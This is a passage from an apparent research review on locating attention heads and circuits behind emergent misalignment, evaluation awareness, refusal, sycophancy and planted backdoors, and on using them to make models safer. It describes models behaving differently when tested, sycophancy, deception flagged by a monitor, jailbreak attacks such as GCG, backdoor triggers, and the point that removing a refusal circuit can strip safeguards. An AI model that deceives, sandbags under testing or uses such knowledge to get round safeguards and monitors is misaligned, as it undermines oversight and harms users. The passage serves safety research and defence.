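4. Measure how much closer the residual stream at the last prompt token has moved to $v$ in the chosen layer.

The score for a head $H$ is

$$R(H) = \cos(h_{\text{patched}}, v) - \cos(h_{\text{base}}, v)$$

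where $h$ is the residual stream at that token. For example, the cosine might be 0.10 in the base model, 0.18 in the fine-tuned model and 0.12 after the patch. The head's score would be 0.02, a quarter of the gap.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) uses a simpler score, the dot product of a head's output with a persona vector. Three heads stood out in each of two models, one Qwen and one Llama, and steering those heads strengthened the persona. The dot product doesn't measure a head's indirect effects through later heads, which patching does.

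As with the head scores for sycophancy and refusal, neither score shows that the model's answers depend on the head. The cosine used for the patching score can also rise when the rest of the activation shrinks, even if the head writes nothing along $v$. And although the direction comes from the tokens of complete replies, the patching score is measured before the reply begins, so it could miss heads that act only while the model is writing. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a study of how to prevent emergent misalignment, addresses this timing problem by running separate experiments on the prompt and on each token as the model generates it.

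### Three recurring heads

Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on Turner's medical, financial and sports datasets. On 168 prompts outside the training topics, the copies gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. They traced the misalignment towards layer 23 of 36, where steering along a direction also increased it. In the sports model, for example, steering raised the number of misaligned answers from 30 to 48 out of 80.

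They scored all 368 heads in the earlier layers and kept the top five for each model. Three heads appeared in all three lists: heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18, counting from zero. All the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22. Three lists of five heads chosen at random from those six layers would share about 0.01 heads on average.

The three searches were not independent, however. The models had the same starting weights and similar training data, and the researchers calculated every direction from the same 50 pairs of replies, all written by the medical model. The researchers also trained a fourth copy on good medical advice but did not report a ranking of its heads, so the recurring heads might respond to any fine-tuning on advice, good or bad.

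To test the heads' effect on behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir ran the base model alongside each fine-tuned model on the same text. At every token, they replaced the outputs of the five heads in the fine-tuned model with the base model's outputs. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, and its last column is an average over ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Unmodified | Five traced heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
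|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In every model, replacing the traced heads left fewer misaligned answers than replacing any of the ten random sets of heads did. The answers remained coherent, and scores on a 30-question maths test changed by at most one question. Replacing the five heads traced in the medical model barely changed the preference between misaligned and aligned replies in the model trained on good advice.

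This is good evidence that the heads contribute to misalignment in the financial and sports models, where the replacement removed about three quarters of it. The evidence is weaker for the medical model, where random replacements lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 5.4 points, a third of the 16-point drop. Its five heads had also accounted for only 22% of the shift towards the direction, compared with about half in the other two models. Misaligned answers persisted in all three models, so the heads are not a complete circuit.

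The generated answers came from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. In the medical model, the traced heads exceeded the random average by 10.6 points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2), but intervals based on so few prompts tend to be too narrow. The prompts were also unusual, because the medical model had already given a misaligned reply to each. This may explain why all three unmodified models were more misaligned on these nine prompts than on the 168 others.

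### Transplants between fine-tuned models

Heads at the same address can do different jobs, so Haseeb and Tahir also exchanged the outputs of the three shared heads between models. They measured $S$, the model's preference for a misaligned reply over an aligned one, using fixed text instead of generated answers. The share of the heads' effect that a donor model restored is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{donor's heads}} - S_{\text{base heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}} - S_{\text{base heads}}}$$

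A value of 1 means that the donor's heads affect the preference as much as the target model's own.

| Donor | Into the medical model | Into the financial model | Into the sports model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Financial | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

On average, the financial and sports heads were almost perfectly interchangeable, while the medical heads had a weaker effect in the other two models. Recovery on single prompts varied widely, from 0.02 to 2.73. On one of the nine prompts, inserting the base model's heads increased the preference for the misaligned reply in all three models, so the heads they replaced can at least occasionally reduce that preference.

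The transplant results are evidence that the heads carry similar information in all three models. But each head's output depends on the donor's earlier layers, so the heads may only relay a signal that arises there. The fourth model, which was trained on good advice, would have been a useful donor. If its heads had also restored the preference, the signal could not have been specific to misalignment. The researchers also did not test whether transplanted heads restore misaligned answers when the model writes freely.

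A model trained on insecure code would be an even more informative donor, because its direction resembled the others so little in Olmo. If the search found the same heads and a transplant worked, the heads would be more general than any one direction. If it found different heads, emergent misalignment would probably need at least two atlas entries. Haseeb and Tahir also call for independent training runs and new prompts, and larger models remain untested.

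### Sensitivity to being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's sensitivity to whether it is being tested. It matters because safety tests are supposed to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

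*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters could tell test transcripts from real conversations. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning improved scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family of models, while a tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07.

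Much of this ability came from recognizing the format of prompts. In a second dataset, test prompts could look like casual chat and ordinary prompts could look like benchmark questions. On this dataset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing, and the best model reached only 0.622.

They also gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of plain requests, 12.2% when told the situation was real, and 13.2% when told a grader would assess the answer. Because these opposite cues had nearly the same effect, the lower compliance under grading doesn't show that the models behave well only for tests. Either introduction may make the request seem more serious. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, including by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B.

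### Probes, speech and steering

Heidari and colleagues compared six open models' internal representations of being tested with their statements about it. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in phrases such as "a real user" and "an AI evaluator". In every model, projecting new prompts onto this direction separated benchmark questions from real user messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Results at other layers were often much worse, and fell below chance at some layers of the Olmo models. The benchmark questions and user messages also differed in topic, style and length. The researchers think their matched pairs make it unlikely that the direction tracks these differences, but a test that varied format and purpose separately would be more convincing.

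Nayan and colleagues found signs that a model can contain information it doesn't use. When they rewrote questions about whether a prompt came from a test, the accuracy of Gemma2-9B-Instruct's answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original questions kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The signal therefore doesn't depend on exact wording, although it might depend on subject matter, which the rewrites preserved.

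The models seldom mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected three replies to each of 1,000 benchmark prompts, and another language model scored each reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing its strategy because of the test). At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The probe's score for a prompt only weakly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with rank correlations below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, random directions predicted this at least as well as the probe.

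Such remarks are rare, which limits how strong this correlation could be. If 6% of replies score above zero, as in Olmo3-32B, a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would have a correlation of about 0.41. For Nemotron3-49B, where 0.17% do, the limit is about 0.07. All the prompts also came from one benchmark, so the probe had little difference in context to detect. The result shows that this probe cannot predict which replies will mention a test, but it is only weak evidence that the representation and the remarks are unrelated.

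Steering experiments support some causal link. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "evaluator" side, the average score for mentioning a test rose by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, compared with unsteered replies. In Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular and many replies were empty. Since the direction came from prompts that mention evaluators, steering may simply make the model talk about evaluation without changing how it interprets the prompt.

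Nayan and colleagues found that steering one layer had almost no effect in the three models they tried. Steering layers 4, 9 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct together lowered its AUROC for recognising tests by up to 0.123, while random control vectors did not. Steering these layers also changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. The model became safer when steered towards "deployment" and riskier when steered towards "evaluation", the opposite of what would happen if it behaved well only under observation. One possibility is that the "evaluation" direction partly represents a scenario being unreal, which would fit the higher compliance with hypothetical requests.

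Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the 37 models and found only one significant correlation among the 15 pairs. Models that recognised tests well were less affected by the way a harmful request was introduced ($\rho = -0.79$), even after the researchers controlled for model size. The ability to recognise tests in transcripts was unrelated to the strength of the probe signal. Some of the missing correlations could reflect noisy measurements, because many models scored near chance. Even so, a single "awareness score" would be a poor guide to the other measures.

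### How the signal develops in training

The Olmo models are useful because their developers released versions from several stages of training. Heidari and colleagues found that the base models already partly separated test prompts from ordinary ones. The separation improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. The directions from the three later stages were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

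| Share of replies with any sign of awareness | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference optimisation | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning version | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Mentions of testing also became more common after fine-tuning. The rise in the larger reasoning model may be partly because it writes out its reasoning, which gives it more room to comment on the prompt. Steering had a larger effect at each successive stage only in the smaller model, although the paper's summary does not limit the claim to that model. In the larger model, steering had the largest effect in the base version, a smaller effect after fine-tuning, and an intermediate effect in the reasoning version.

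These studies identify directions and layers, but no published study appears to trace evaluation awareness to particular heads or connections. The closest attempt is a small pilot by Nayan and colleagues, who looked for matching sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-3-1B and mostly found features for formatting. Researchers could take the search further by tracing towards a direction, comparing a run on a test prompt with a run on an ordinary prompt in the same format. Steering single layers has a weak effect, which suggests that the signal may be spread out, so the search would need to patch groups of heads as well as single ones. Researchers would then have to check separately whether those heads affect what the model says about testing and whether they affect how it responds to harmful requests.

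## Using a located circuit to make a model safer

Once researchers know which heads or neurons contribute to a behaviour, they can try to change the behaviour by changing those parts. Zhang and colleagues are optimistic about this approach in their survey, arguing that progress through larger models and more data is running into bottlenecks, so developers should also improve models by changing their internal components. A developer can scale a component, which means multiplying its output by a constant, or fine-tune its weights and freeze the rest of the model.

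The case for using either method to make a model safer has five premises:

1. The located components cause the behaviour.
2. Changing them changes what the model writes in ordinary use, and not only the readout of an experiment.
3. Little else changes.
4. The effect holds on new prompts, against people who try to undo it, and after further training.
5. The result is better than what methods without a map achieve.

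Patching tests whether components cause a behaviour, but it provides little evidence for the other premises. Side effects are also a concern, because ablating the heads and MLP blocks that one task relies on usually harms other tasks.

### Scaling the refusal circuit

Chu and colleagues strengthened the detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons that they had found in six chat models. For each head, they scaled $W_O^h$, the matrix that writes its output into the residual stream. For each neuron $j$, they scaled $w_j$, the vector that it adds to the stream:

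$$W_O^{h} \leftarrow 2.0\, W_O^{h}, \qquad w_j \leftarrow 1.5\, w_j$$

A permanent edit scaled the top 3% of detection and refusal heads by a factor of two and, in some models, also scaled the top 1% of safety neurons. The edit requires no training and does not slow the model down.

They tested the edit mainly with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Another language model, Llama Guard, judged whether each reply was safe. They first used strings optimised against the original models, then new ones optimised against the edited models. They also measured over-refusal on 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful. All figures in the table are percentages.

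| Model | Safe replies, original model | Safe replies, edited model, old strings | Safe replies, edited model, new strings | Over-refusal, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72 | 99 | 98 | 38.8 → 45.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 55 | 95 | 87 | 69.4 → 64.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 87 | 62 | 31.6 → 48.3 |
| Guanaco-7B | 6 | 45 | 18 | 19.7 → 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 89 | 70 | 18.8 → 28.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 | 100 | 89 | 26.1 → 35.9 |

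The edit raised the average share of safe replies from 42% to 86% with the old strings. With the new strings the average was 71%, so an attacker with access to the edited weights can undo part of the gain. The gains also vary with the type of attack. When another language model kept rewording the request, safe replies rose from 48% to 94% in Qwen3-4B, but only from 4% to 20% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 6% in Guanaco-7B.

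The paper describes the increases in over-refusal as marginal, but in Mistral-7B the rate rose by half. The abstract gives an average accuracy loss of 1.7% on four standard benchmarks, but the losses in the results table average about 2.0 percentage points. Some individual losses were much larger, such as 7.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B on a test of physical common sense. Perplexity in Llama-2-7B rose from 11.6 to 18.4.

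The circuit map predicted these side effects poorly. Llama-2-7B was the only model in which over-refusal fell, though the map would have led one to expect a rise. Doubling a head's output doubles it on harmless prompts too. In Llama-2-7B, safe requests that look harmful already produced more than half the refusal-head signal that harmful requests did, so doubling it would raise it above the level that harmful requests produced before the edit.

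The map also did not show how much to strengthen the heads. In Llama-2-7B, doubling the strength of the top 3% of both kinds of head gave 85% safe replies under the GCG attack, but tripling it gave 5%. In Qwen3-4B, the figures were 94% and 9%. Strengthening more of the circuit could also make a model less safe. Under a second attack, ADV-LLM, Llama-3-8B gave 89% safe replies with both kinds of head doubled in strength, but 27% when the researchers also scaled the safety neurons.

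Chu and colleagues compared the edit with two defences that need no training. One is steering along the refusal direction. The other is SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt and combines the results. The table shows the percentage of safe replies to 100 GCG prompts.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 45 | 59 |
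| SmoothLLM | 100 | 92 | 99 |
| Activation steering | 82 | 70 | 96 |
| Scaled circuit | 98 | 95 | 100 |

Scaling the circuit did better than steering, especially in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. SmoothLLM, which uses no information about the model's internals, did about as well as the scaled circuit, but it ran the model on six copies of every prompt. Latent adversarial training, which requires training the model further, reached 100% in Llama-3-8B, compared with 99% for the scaled circuit in the same test. The scaled circuit's advantage over these two methods is therefore that it needs less computation.

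The study did not scale the same number of randomly chosen heads and neurons for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on choosing the right ones. The researchers also did not test whether the circuit stays the same after further fine-tuning, which they list as a limitation.

### Fine-tuning only the located heads

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of sycophancy, did include a random control. It studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama-2-13B nearly always apologised when challenged and kept only 19% of its correct answers.

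They used path patching to find the heads that made an apology more likely, by comparing a message that challenged the assistant with a similar one that agreed. About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. Replacing the outputs of these heads with averages, one head after another, reduced apologies from 100% to 18%. They then trained the top 64 heads on conversations in which the assistant defends correct answers and revises wrong ones, and froze the rest of the model. They call this supervised pinpoint tuning.

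The table compares it with training the whole model on the same data and with LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to a model's weight matrices.

| Training of Llama-2-13B | Correct answers kept | Score on school maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| Whole model | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| 64 located heads | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| 64 random heads | 74.1% | – |
| LoRA | 79.7% | 37.9% |
| LoRA in the located heads only | 86.2% | 36.9% |

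Training the located heads reduced sycophancy slightly more than training the whole model, without the loss in maths. The contrast was greater in Mistral-7B, where whole-model training lowered the score on a reasoning test from 66% to 8%, while the score was 67% after training the located heads.

Training randomly chosen heads produced about four fifths of the gain (55 of 68 points), so most of the benefit came from training a small set of heads on suitable data. Using the map to choose the heads added about 13 points, and the random result varied by about 5 points between repetitions, so the map probably helped. It also reduced the number of heads needed, since training the top 32 located heads kept 77% of correct answers, slightly more than training 64 random ones.

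The advantage was smaller in overall accuracy after a challenge, which was 47.6% with the located heads and 45.9% with random ones. Both measures matter because a model that keeps its correct answers when challenged can also keep its wrong ones.

LoRA also preserved the model's maths ability, so avoiding damage to other abilities did not require locating the circuit either. Combining LoRA with the located heads preserved more correct answers than LoRA alone.

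Little of the improvement carried over to other kinds of sycophancy. On questions about philosophy, politics and language research, which test whether the model echoes the user's stated views, the rate fell only from 83.5% to 81.3%. Training the whole model gave a similar rate, 80.7%. This fits later evidence that models respond to doubt and to stated opinions largely through different heads. A developer who treated sycophancy as one behaviour with one circuit would have fixed only part of the problem.

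Genadi and colleagues later reduced the same kind of capitulation by steering heads instead of training them. Their probes, trained on one set of factual questions, also worked on others, which is some evidence that the signal is not specific to one dataset.

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a located circuit to protect safety during later training. They found a set of heads and neurons that supports refusal, then fine-tuned the model to be more helpful, a kind of training that can weaken refusals. Ordinary LoRA lowered the share of harmless replies to harmful requests from 95.0% to 89.3%. With their circuit-based method, the share was about 94.0%.

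The paper's abstract says that the training excluded the safety circuit, but its method section describes training only that circuit. If the method section is right, the training changed only a small part of the model, and that alone could explain why most refusals remained.

### Where a fact is located and where an edit works

These methods assume that the place where patching locates a behaviour is also a good place to change it. The main evidence against this assumption comes from research on editing facts. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose which MLP blocks to edit when inserting a new fact. Their method, ROME, worked well, which seemed to confirm that the tracing had found the right place.

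In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits succeed most where the tracing effect is largest, as they should if tracing is a good guide to where to edit. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly, such as that Paris is in France. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and then used ROME at each of those layers to make the model give a false answer.

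Stronger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that editing methods normally use, yet edits inside that range still worked.

Hase and colleagues also fitted statistical models to predict edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. These figures probably exaggerate how much the choice of layer matters. Edits succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation must come from that one layer. Consistently high success at the other layers also leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers got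 similar results with other editing methods, measures of success and models, so this lack of variation is unlikely to explain the whole result.

They then changed the task to be more like tracing. Tracing did predict success to some extent when the edit had to restore the correct answer on a prompt corrupted with noise. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

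One plausible explanation is that an edit can succeed without replacing the stored fact. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a new signal from one layer can outweigh the original signal from another. A successful edit would then show that a layer can control the answer, but not that the answer originally came from that layer.

There is less evidence on safety behaviours, and it is mixed. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, adding the refusal direction in the layers with the largest patching effects reduced harmful replies less than a third as much as adding it in the layers where the direction was strongest. In *Weight Patching*, which studied instruction-following, the heads with the largest patching effects contained little of what fine-tuning had added. The sycophancy experiment is more favourable, since the located heads did better than random ones.

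A direct test would repeat the fact-by-fact design with attention heads. Researchers could measure each head's patching effect on refusal, edit the heads one at a time, and check whether a head's patching effect predicts how much editing it changes the generated replies. They would also need to include heads with small patching effects, because editing only the top-ranked heads cannot show whether the ranking is useful.

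### Monitoring a located signal

A developer can also use a circuit without changing the model, by monitoring the signal it carries. Monitoring components that cause a behaviour has an advantage, because the behaviour should be harder to produce without them. This advantage is smaller if the model has redundant paths, since it may produce the behaviour through one that isn't monitored.

The best demonstration so far uses a direction in activation space rather than a circuit. The deception detector for Qwen3-14B flagged deception before the model wrote a false report, and steering then made the model report honestly in more than half of such runs.

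Detection heads are another candidate for monitoring. In Llama-2-7B, their average signal was 0.065 on harmful requests and 0.017 on safe requests that look harmful. In Guanaco-7B, the averages were 0.112 and 0.038. These averages do not show how often a monitor would misclassify individual requests. Chu and colleagues measured the signals to learn what the heads respond to, not to test them as a monitor. A useful test would report false alarms and missed harmful requests, including requests with attack strings designed to keep the signal low.

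### Looking for planted triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model, together with a trigger that switches it on. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find it because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced a harmless backdoor in Gaperon-8B, a French and English model. A trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens), present since pre-training, makes the model switch from English to French. They measured the switch by the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens, and corrupted the prompt by replacing the trigger with noise.

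The study found three stages in the circuit. First, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger at the last token, each accounting for at most about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, where no component adds much to it. Finally, the MLP block in the last layer, which accounts for about 62% of the effect, turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens.

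Monitoring can miss the signal in the middle stage. The researchers trained probes to tell French from English on ordinary sentences. On prompts with the trigger, the probes classified the activations as English from about layer 17 to layer 26, even though corrupting the last token at those layers stopped the switch to French. The paper describes the signal as orthogonal to the model's French direction, but its own checks found no stable French direction in most of those layers. It is safer to conclude only that probes trained on ordinary sentences miss the signal. A probe trained on triggered prompts might detect it, but only someone who already knew the trigger could train one.

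Corrupting the last token is also a poor defence. The model uses the activation at that position to choose its next token, so corrupting it damages much more than the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues saw the model produce nonsense in some cases, but they did not measure the damage systematically.

*SafeSeek* removes backdoors more selectively. Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in each of two 8-billion-parameter models: a phrase that causes a refusal, a pair of letters that unlocks harmful replies, and a poetic style that makes the model misclassify news. They gave every neuron two switches, one for a cleaned model and one for a backdoor circuit, and used gradients to learn which switches to turn off. The cleaned model had to treat prompts containing the trigger as if it were absent, while the backdoor circuit, by itself, had to respond to the trigger.

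In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off 0.42% of neurons cut the refusal trigger's success rate from 100% to 0%, and to 0.4% on a different dataset. The model's maths score fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. The poetic trigger was harder to remove. In the same model, it still worked 15% of the time on the original dataset and 30% on news from another source.

The paper concludes that backdoor circuits are separate from the parts a model uses for ordinary tasks, but its results support this only for the few neurons that were removed. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit that could produce the triggered refusal on its own contained about 6.8% of the neurons. Cleaning the model removed only 0.18% of its neurons, so nearly all of that circuit must have remained. Most of the circuit probably does general processing that the backdoor also relies on.

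Another result shows why researchers should check a model's general ability after removing a backdoor. When Yu and colleagues trained the switches without forcing each one to be fully on or off, the trigger's success again fell to 0%, but so did the maths score. The backdoor had disappeared only because the model no longer worked.

Both studies began with a known trigger, which an auditor usually would not have. They show that researchers who know the trigger can trace a backdoor and sometimes remove it with little effort. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that their three stages could serve as a template for other triggers of this kind. No one has yet tested whether an auditor could use the template to find an unknown trigger, and the researchers could not get a clear result even for a second known trigger in the same model, one that switches English to German.

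The same maps could help someone weaken a model's safeguards, since removing the refusal circuit found by *SafeSeek* made the model comply with most harmful requests.

### Checking what training removed

Safety training can stop a behaviour in tests while leaving its mechanism in place. Kulumba and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove planted behaviours. The sycophancy experiments gave a milder example. After preference training, models agreed with fewer false claims but still represented the falsehood much as before.

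A researcher can repeat the original search after training to look for what remains. Chen and colleagues did this with their sycophancy heads. The direct effect of one important head, head 39 of layer 16 in Llama-2-13B, fell from 3.77% to 0.64%, and the effects of the other leading heads also shrank. So the training reduced the influence of the heads it targeted, at least on this kind of prompt.

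This does not show that the mechanism is gone. Other heads might produce the behaviour in response to different wording, and path patching measured only direct effects on the output. A stronger test would be to copy the old model's activations for the located heads into the trained model. If the sycophantic answers returned, it would mean that the later layers could still act on the old signal and that training had changed only what feeds into them. If they did not return, researchers could search for other routes using new prompts.

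Such a check would be most useful after a developer has trained away a serious behaviour and wants to know how easily it might come back. It is still a proposal, and its nearest precedent is the repeated path patching.

### Simpler tools and released models

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks in full. They recommended starting from a concrete safety problem, choosing a task that measures progress on it, and trying simple tools such as prompting, probes and steering before more complicated ones.

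Much of the evidence on located circuits fits this advice. SmoothLLM matched the results of scaling the refusal circuit without locating any circuit, and LoRA achieved most of the reduction in sycophancy without harming the model's maths. A developer who had tried only the circuit-based method could easily have attributed gains to locating the circuit that were available without it.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious goal of full understanding the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits. The French trigger illustrates one reason to keep the more detailed tools. A language probe, the obvious simple method, missed a signal that patching could follow through every layer. Simple tools tend to work when researchers know what to look for, but otherwise circuit tracing may be worth the extra effort.

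The two positions are compatible in practice if each circuit-based intervention has to beat a simple baseline. Refusal experiments would compare a scaled circuit against steering, scaled random components and a defence such as SmoothLLM, and test each with fresh attacks. Fine-tuning experiments would include random heads and LoRA as baselines.

None of the interventions or audits described here involved a model awaiting release. Anthropic came closer with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's system card, the safety report that accompanies it, says that when researchers suppressed internal representations related to being tested, misaligned behaviour became more common in some evaluations. They used this result to judge how far the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. But the evidence came from directions and learned features, and did not require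 a map of the heads and connections that produce them. There still appears to be no public case of a developer basing a release decision on a patched circuit.
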